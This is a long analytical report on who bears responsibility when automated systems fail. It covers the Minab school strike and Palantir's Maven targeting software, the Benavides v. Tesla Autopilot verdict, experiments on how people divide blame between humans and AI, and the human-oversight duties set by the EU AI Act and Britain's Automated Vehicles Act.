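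Bloomberg's sources described a series of preventable lapses rather than one decisive error, which makes Minab a clear case of the problem of many hands. The degree-of-responsibility measure does little to distinguish between the people involved, because it gives a degree of 1 to anyone whose objection alone would have removed the school from the list. It is more useful to compare what each person knew and whether they could reasonably have objected. By that standard, the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings bear more blame than the lawyer or imagery specialist who saw a label presented with confidence and had minutes to consider it.

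### What Maven did and what its users expected

According to Bloomberg's sources, some Centcom staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the quality of the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said no evidence pointed to its software as the cause of the strike. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government remains responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users can come to expect more of an AI system than its formal role covers.

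Both accounts could be true. Palantir may have delivered what the contract required while Centcom's staff relied on a check that nobody had bought.

Staff could easily have come to believe this. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and someone who sees the results together may assume that the software has compared them and found no conflict. If no warning appears, the user may conclude that a target has passed a check. But a system that never checks for old intelligence also shows no warning, and users can't tell the difference unless the software displays what it has checked and when. Automation bias makes it easier to confuse the two cases.

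A contract between the organisations can settle who pays for a failure, but it does not correct this belief, because an analyst with a list to finish has probably never read it. If the company thinks the military is verifying the data, and the military's staff think the software is, then nobody is verifying it, and each side can blame the other.

The Pentagon had the main duty to prevent this misunderstanding, since it signed the contract, deployed the system and trained the users. Palantir's share of the responsibility depends on facts that are not public. If its salespeople or trainers implied that Maven would catch contradictions, or if its engineers knew that users believed this and did nothing, the contract would be a poor moral defence. If the company stated plainly in its training that Maven does not check how old intelligence is, it would have a much better defence.

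Palantir later added checks of this kind, which suggests they had been feasible but does not prove the company was careless to leave them out. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The customer's choices matter too. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". On his account, the omission began with what the military asked for, before anyone at Centcom misunderstood the product.

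CNN described a platform that did warn about old intelligence, which complicates the account of misplaced trust. The reports do not say whether this platform was Maven. If it was, the staff who expected such warnings were right, and the fault lies mainly with those who bypassed them. If it was a separate system, staff may have assumed that Maven would resolve the doubts raised by the other system's warnings.

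In either case, correcting the misunderstanding might not have saved the school. Commanders willing to bypass one warning to save time might have bypassed another from Maven. A clearer contract or better training would have helped most if reviewers had also had time to check the site themselves and the authority to hold back the strike.

### The human decision and the UN's finding

The military says people make the final decision. Cooper said AI helps staff process large amounts of information, while humans decide what to attack and when. No public information contradicts this for the Minab strike, so humans were in the loop.

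The lawyers and commanders who took part gave little protection, because they had neither a correct description of the site nor much time to question a wrong one. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the military should not base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. The Minab strike would probably have met that standard, which seems a sensible minimum, because lawyers and commanders were involved. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow.

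A more useful rule would specify what the approving officer must see, such as the date someone last verified the site and one recent piece of evidence from outside the target database. An officer approving the Minab site under such a rule would have had to look at a current image of a school or admit that nobody had obtained one.

The laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, so a signature alone is not enough. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do this. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and amounted to a war crime. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base.

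According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission judged that the failure went beyond negligence because the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. Recklessness roughly means noticing a risk and going ahead anyway, whereas negligence means missing a risk one should have noticed. If commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence, this would support the mission's view. But a general warning that many entries are old is weaker proof of recklessness than a warning about this particular building, and the press reports do not establish that anyone received a warning about the building. A court would also have to establish what particular people knew, whereas the mission's statement is about the United States as a whole.

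The mission's account differs from Bloomberg's in one respect. It says that the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas Bloomberg's sources emphasized the old IRGC label. The two accounts are compatible, because a report that a commander was present would seem more credible if the database called the building a military facility. But if that report put the site on the first day's list, the database and Maven explain less of the decision, and someone also failed to check a recent claim.

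The US government rejected the findings. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said Iran's government was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes, and that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The State Department said it gave the report no credibility. As reported, neither the White House nor the State Department addressed how the school came to be a target. The report is not legally binding, though prosecutors could use its findings in an international court.

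### What the military and Palantir did afterwards

After a notable strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. They finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and both indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July.

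Officials disagree about why. One told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because the investigation needed to exclude any agency involved in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the outdated label and would have been reviewing its own work. Other sources said both reviews could have gone ahead together. They suspected leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment, because a year earlier a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

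CNN's sources also said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry had learned from its interviews, although commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If so, the secrecy did practical as well as political harm, because the air campaign continued while the people running it could not read about their own mistake. Uber, by contrast, corrected most of the faults behind the Tempe crash before its test drivers returned to the road. Lewis argued that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine decides.

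Palantir has added functions to Maven that flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. They "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to a source in Bloomberg's report, quoted by Hindustan Times. Zee News adds that the functions have already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but we can't tell how well they work without knowing how many anomalies they miss and how many false alarms they raise.

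The new checks can only compare the information that Maven receives. They would have caught the Minab error if they had included the analyst's 2019 note, recent satellite images or a public map showing the school. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps. This would be inexpensive and largely independent of the military's own records, although public maps also contain errors and an enemy could try to manipulate them.

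The change also gives staff a better reason to expect Maven to catch bad intelligence, so they may check even less themselves. Centcom could test for this by adding known civilian sites with old military labels to practice target lists. It could then count how many the software flags and how many of the rest human reviewers catch.

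## How a jury and experiments divided blame between people and automation

No court has yet divided the blame for the Minab strike. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal car crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which made the car and its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In experiments using invented cases, some participants blamed a human more when a machine was involved, while others mostly blamed managers.

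### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane and limiting it to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph, which overrode Autopilot's speed limit but left its steering on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

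The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. McGee drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

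McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee settled with them separately and was not a defendant. Bloom dismissed claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, as Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reported. That left the jury to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers of its risks. The plaintiffs alleged three design faults:

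- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for.
- It monitored whether drivers held the wheel, but not whether they watched the road.
- It did not brake for hazards outside the car's lane.

### From 33% to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found for the plaintiffs. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), it valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla had to pay 33% of each, or $19.5 million and $23.1 million. It does not owe the driver's 67% share, about $86 million.

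The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee's share of the fault did not reduce this sum, so Tesla owes about $243 million in total. Less than a fifth of that comes directly from Tesla's 33% share of the fault.

The percentage may still matter for the $200 million in punitive damages. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla argues that the cap applies to the compensation it owes, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million. If the cap is based on the plaintiffs' whole loss, the limit would be $387 million and the award would stand. Hanson Bridgett found it hard to call $200 million unreasonable for a company worth about $1 trillion. The award is only 0.02% of that value, though the firm gave a figure a hundred times too small.

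The jury may have awarded part of the punitive damages for something other than the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that Tesla had concealed the car's data. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) denied this and complained that Bloom had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages but let the lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had imposed punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she is right, the $200 million is poor evidence of how responsible the jury thought Tesla was for the death.

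It is also unclear how the jurors chose 33%. Their shares had to add up to 100%, so assigning more blame to McGee meant assigning less to Tesla. Degrees of responsibility on the Chockler–Halpern measure don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and a fault in Autopilot, each has a degree of 1.

### Reckless or misled

Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness was the only cause of the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and he knew the junction and had always braked there himself. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. According to Tesla, he also admitted that he had never read the manual, so a better manual would have made no difference. It adds that if it was at fault at all, McGee's share of the blame should be much closer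 to 100% than to 67%.

The plaintiffs reply that McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). His testimony supports them only in part. He knew that the car could not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job, but he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. Bloom cited his expectation that Autopilot would avoid the collision when she ruled that his unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible.

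It is less clear that Tesla gave him this belief. McGee said he had probably watched videos about the car, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. But there was no evidence that he had heard the bold claims of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Cummings had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself, but McGee did not believe that.

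The result of the but-for test depends on the alleged fault. Tesla's best defence concerns braking. Its expert drove other 2019 cars at night towards the side of a Tahoe at about McGee's speed, and Tesla says none of the best-rated models could have avoided the crash. The plaintiffs thought it unfair that the expert had switched off the cars' driver-assistance features, but they never identified a car that would have stopped.

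That defence does not address the complaint about where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could still use it on Card Sound Road. Tesla replies that only one 2019 model, a Cadillac, enforced such a limit. But the NTSB had already recommended enforcement to Tesla and five other carmakers after an earlier fatal crash, so common practice is a weak excuse. Without automatic steering, McGee might have decided against groping for a phone at 62 mph, but Cummings conceded that nobody could know.

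The plaintiffs' best evidence was about monitoring. In three months, Autopilot locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using it. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. Uber similarly recorded its safety drivers on video that supervisors rarely watched. Cummings thought the stricter rules in a later Tesla recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot by the day of the crash. Tesla answers that his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. They were, but he was looking at the floor, which illustrates the fault the plaintiffs alleged.

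McGee clearly deserves most of the blame. Tesla seems to deserve some too, because it knew McGee kept misusing the system and could have stopped him from using it. Nothing in the evidence makes 33% a better figure than 20% or 40%.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

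Business groups also backed Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that companies will abandon new safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. The concern is serious for the braking claim, which would have required Tesla to do what no competitor did. It applies less to the lockouts, since a company can act on records of misuse without removing the feature. On 9 November, Curley reported that Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash.

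### Blaming the human half of a team

The Benavides jury divided the blame in only one case, so we can't tell how it would have judged McGee in a car without Autopilot. Experiments can make that kind of comparison. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was an AI for some participants and a second human for the rest. Nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault.

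Participants rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100. In the table, d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Study and version | Participants in study | Human partner | AI partner | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, judging oneself | 302 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, judging someone else, serious harm | 602 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 0.71 |
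| 2, judging someone else, minor harm | 602 | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3, judging oneself | 296 | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 4, judging someone else | 601 | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| 4, judging oneself | 601 | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The effect appeared every time, which is reassuring because the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. The second study suggests that it arose because participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions than a human colleague. This difference in perceived freedom statistically accounted for the extra blame, but participants' beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not.

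All four studies used imaginary bank loans, and even the "serious" harm was much less severe than a death. The scenarios also left out the evidence investigators usually look for first, such as who entered what and who could have overruled whom. The effect may therefore be a default people use when they know little, and could shrink once they learn the facts.

### When the overseer has no choice

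In the bank studies, people assumed that the human had more freedom than the machine. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) restricted the human's freedom. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

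Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. By a rough conversion of the published test result, the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in how people ranked their own responsibility, which is a large effect. It accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings of the AI. Ratings of the developer did not differ reliably, so participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible to make up for it.

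An overseer with one option can only accept or reject it, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. People in this position seem to notice how little they contribute, at least when the screen shows five greyed-out buttons. But the group with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI was always right until the last flight. Removing choices can therefore make a system safer while making its overseer feel less responsible.

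The participants were not trained overseers, and nobody was in danger. Faas and colleagues also did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone, though in a real accident that organisation might well have chosen how many options to offer.

### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 US adults acted as jurors in a malpractice case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers used five versions of the case, varying whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

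Participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI had found it than if no AI was involved. When the AI had found it, about 73% sided against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. Participants were more lenient when the AI had missed it too.

Telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced the penalty for disagreeing with it, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reported. Suppose an AI flags ten scans for every real bleed. A careful radiologist will correctly dismiss nine of them, but a jury will hear only about the tenth. Without the error rate, jurors can easily treat that flag as a clear warning that any competent doctor would have acted on.

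Jurors also care about how the radiologist worked. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors, split into two groups, considered a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of the case, but reviewed the scan once in one version and twice in the other. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when they reviewed it twice.

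### Workers who blamed their managers

*Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, November 2026) reported a survey in which blame shifted to higher levels of the organisation. TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, polled 514 US workers in industries such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. They read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. Either a person had written it, an AI had drafted it and a person had reviewed it, or an AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

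Among workers told that an unreviewed AI draft had caused a serious injury, 56% blamed the company's leaders or its safety department (28% each), and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. When the procedure was written by a person, 49% blamed leaders or the safety department. When the AI draft had been reviewed, 39% did, presumably because some people blamed the reviewer instead. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 17-point gap between reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts is unlikely to be chance. The seven-point gap between the unreviewed draft and the human-written procedure could easily be chance. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people blame managers for skipping a review, but weak evidence that they blame them for using AI.

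TRADESAFE benefits commercially when companies worry about safety, and its vice president used the results to argue that a named person should sign off every such document. Many respondents were also judging people like their own bosses, so they may have been more willing than outsiders to blame them.

The survey also shows why managers might not expect this blame. Among company leaders, 74% said someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, but only 23% of safety professionals agreed. Some leaders may be relying on a check that nobody performs, as some staff at Centcom reportedly did with Maven. Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for such errors.

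### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions and offered participants different people to blame.

| Case or study | What varied | Whose responsibility people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | Nothing, since it was a single case | Driver and manufacturer |
| Bank teams | Whether the partner was an AI or a human | The human team member |
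| Drone | Number of available actions | Overseer, AI and developer |
| Radiology | Use and findings of the AI, and its error rates | Radiologist |
| Safety documents | Who wrote the document and whether anyone reviewed it | Employee, leadership, safety department and others |

Participants who can blame only a human or a machine will often choose the human, since holding a machine to account seems odd. Workers who could also choose the leadership or the safety department blamed the employee much less. The mock jurors decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so we can't tell whether they would have preferred to blame the hospital. In the Uber case, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, so no court could divide the criminal blame between her and the company.

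People also assign blame according to how much control someone appears to have. The bank employee seemed freer than the AI, and the radiologist could have accepted the AI's finding. The drone overseer with one button had almost no control, and the employee who handled a document had not necessarily been asked to check it. McGee had plenty of control, but Tesla could have restricted him and had evidence that it should.

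Finally, it matters who was hurt. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot, which gives a jury more reason to compensate them but does not change how well Tesla designed the system.

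### Whether people deserve the blame they get

These studies measure how people assign blame, and people can assign it wrongly. In the bank experiments, the first person did the same thing whether their partner was a human or an AI. Blaming that person more when the partner was an AI could be a reasonable guess, because humans often can overrule software, but someone still has to check whether this person could. Without that check, the person can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

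The drone experiment has a similar problem. None of the six actions could have prevented the last crash, so under the but-for test, no participant caused it by choosing badly. Having several options still made participants feel more responsible than having one, although some may also have been thinking of earlier crashes.

Jurors who were more lenient because the radiologist took a second look had a better reason, since a second look can be a sign of care. But it is weak evidence of care if the hospital requires it mainly to impress juries and allows only five seconds for it.

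Blame depends on what each person's duties were, what they knew or should have known, and what they could have done. The Benavides jury heard evidence on all of this, so its verdict deserves more weight than a survey answer, even if the percentage of blame it assigned is rough. It also heard about Musk's predictions and Tesla's handling of data, which Tesla says prejudiced the jury.

Mistaken blame can also make the work worse. If radiologists learn that juries punish them for overruling an AI that turns out to be right, they have a reason to accept its flags even when they think it is wrong. That would protect them in court and catch a few more bleeds and cancers, but it would also send more healthy patients for unnecessary tests and make radiologists less useful as a check on the AI.

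## European and British law on who must oversee an automated system

Juries divide responsibility after an accident, but the European Union and Britain have also tried to divide it beforehand by statute, in very different ways. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee risky AI systems and requires companies to equip those people for the job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets a vehicle drive itself only if it is safe without anyone watching the road, and makes a company responsible for how it drives. Both laws date from 2024, and most of the relevant duties have not yet taken effect.

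### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The AI Act divides the duties for "high-risk" systems between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Article 14 mainly concerns design. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a developer must build a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
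- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The developer can build the necessary safeguards into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the developer of a brain-bleed detector could hide its score until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. The developer could instead tell hospitals to have radiologists read the scan first, which is cheaper for the developer but easier for a busy hospital to ignore.

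According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the regulator and the developer or distributor. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the developer.

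Together, the two articles come close to Leveson's conditions for real control. Article 26 gives the overseer authority, and Article 14 requires the system to give her usable feedback. Both articles place their duties on organisations, so a regulator can use them to fine a hospital but not its radiologist. The maximum fine is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Placing the duties on organisations should make it somewhat harder for a company to use its overseer as a moral crumple zone, although she can still face a negligence claim or a prosecution under national law.

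### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Police and border forces are likely to be among the main users of these systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

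The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, also allow a loose reading of "separately". One of the two people can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both checks. Two officers could therefore look at the same blurred photograph in turn, with the second already knowing the first one's answer. Experiments can test how much a second checker adds in such conditions.

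The rule is narrow and would not have covered the gun alert at Kenwood, because that software was identifying an object, not a person.

### Which life-safety systems count

A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use or because it falls under the product safety laws listed in Annex I. The second route generally applies when the AI is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission has published draft examples of the Annex III uses, including on its *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure* pages.

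| Use of AI | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls or dispatching responders | High-risk (Annex III) |
| Only transcribing emergency calls | Outside the high-risk list |
| Adjusting traffic lights | High-risk (Annex III) |
| Reading medical scans | High-risk if the device needs an outside assessment (Annex I) |
| Driving a car | High-risk, but Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly |
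| Choosing military targets | Exempt |

A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A tool that tells an emergency call-taker how serious a call sounds is therefore high-risk even if the call-taker decides what to do. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) offer guidance on this classification but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

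The draft examples rely heavily on how directly a system affects safety. For instance, software that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid falls outside the category, although the Commission accepts that wrong forecasts could affect the grid's stability. This keeps the category manageable but may exclude some dangerous systems. At Minab, the fatal error was reportedly a wrong description in a database, which, like a grid forecast, only informed other people's decisions.

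The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, leaves cars to vehicle law and several other kinds of product to their own laws. Those laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which covers Article 14 but not Article 26. European vehicle law should therefore come to require self-driving systems that people can oversee, but nothing in this plan requires a taxi company to hire enough competent people to oversee them.

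The exemption for military AI is much broader. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, it covers any system designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs it. A European army could use a purely military version of Maven without complying with either article. The Act's recitals describe international law as the more suitable framework for military AI.

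### A later start, with exceptions

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the Annex III uses from August 2026, and to Annex I products a year later. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of an old model. For example, if a developer first sold a scan-reading tool in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design, a private clinic could buy a copy in 2029 without taking on any Article 26 duties to the people who oversee it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

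The exception lets hospitals keep equipment that works. But it gives developers an incentive to leave old designs unchanged, and the people who supervise an old system may need as much support as those who supervise a new one.

### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act does not give an injured person a right to compensation, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, provides one for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

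Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the software, including a defect caused by a faulty update or by the lack of an update needed for safety. This rule is meant for defects like the one in the Waymo release that made some cars drive away from stopped school buses.

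The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, a developer may therefore lose a compensation case because nobody could properly oversee its system.

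Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an essay for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that a court must also presume a causal link if the system's complexity makes it excessively difficult to explain how the AI caused the harm. This slightly understates the victim's burden, because she still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

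The directive covers manufacturers and some others in the supply chain, but not a hospital that merely uses the product. A patient who blames a hospital for giving its radiologists too little time must still sue under national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove.

### Britain's self-driving test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "autonomously", and do so safely and legally. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, the Act defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously if its equipment is in control and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate driving intervention". Uber's car in Tempe would have failed this test because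 Vasquez's job was to monitor it for that purpose.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If it breaks the rules and road users suffer loss, the government can issue a notice against it, even if the loss is only "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

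If a vehicle can complete a journey without anyone inside ready to drive, it must also have a licensed no-user-in-charge operator, a company that detects and resolves problems during the journey, such as breakdowns. One organisation can hold both roles, or two can divide them (Mayer Brown, 2024). If two companies divide them, each could rely on the other to catch a problem, as may have happened with Maven.

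Other vehicles need a "user in charge", who can take over for part of the journey. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that this person can claim immunity from prosecution for offences arising from the way the vehicle drives while an authorised feature is engaged. A user who ignores the car's request to take over loses this immunity when the time allowed runs out. The user must also stay fit to drive throughout.

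The Act relies mainly on regulatory penalties for bad driving by software, such as fines and the loss of authorisation, but a company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies certain safety information. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes criminal liability as moving to the self-driving entity, which is a useful simplification.

### What is in force in Britain

Britain has started with passenger services. The part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 on permits for these services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026) reported that the government opened applications that month for pilot self-driving taxi services, with the first journeys expected later in the year.

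In July, ministers put regulations before Parliament that reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles. The reserved terms listed in the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) do not include Tesla's "Autopilot". However, a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself.

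The central part of the scheme is not yet working, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The draft requires vehicles to be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, Parliament must approve the final version, and a consultation on the rest of the framework should follow around the turn of the year. Wider deployment is expected from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

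Until then, nobody can claim the immunity, because it applies only in authorised vehicles. Wayve, a British developer, plans to start with a supervised passenger service. If one of its safety drivers looked away and the car killed someone, the Act would give that driver no more protection than Vasquez had.

### One missed pedestrian

The two regimes are easiest to compare on an accident that involves both a vehicle and a fixed AI system. Suppose a city uses an AI system with cameras to control its traffic lights. The system turns a light green for cars while a woman with a walking frame is still on the crossing, hidden from the camera by a van. The operator in the control room is watching 60 junctions and doesn't notice. A driverless taxi at the front of the queue also fails to detect the woman, pulls away, hits her and breaks her hip. Assume that all the rules above are in force and that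 both systems are new.

| Who | Main question in the EU | Main question in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the traffic-light system | Could the operator see that the camera's view was blocked, and stop the system safely? (Article 14) | Was it careless, or was its product defective? |
| City | Did it give the operator enough training, authority and support? (Article 26) | Was it careless? |
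| Developer of the taxi | Did the taxi meet vehicle-safety law? | Would a careful and competent driver have seen her? |
| Company running the taxi | Did it meet national transport law? | Did it detect the collision and respond properly? |

European law regulates the traffic-light system closely and leaves the automated vehicle mostly to older law, while British law does the reverse. In Europe, the city would also have to report the accident, and might have to suspend the traffic-light system if other junctions had the same blind spot. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act places no duties on whoever runs the lights. The city could put one untrained person in charge of 60 junctions without breaking the Act, although a court might well call that negligent.

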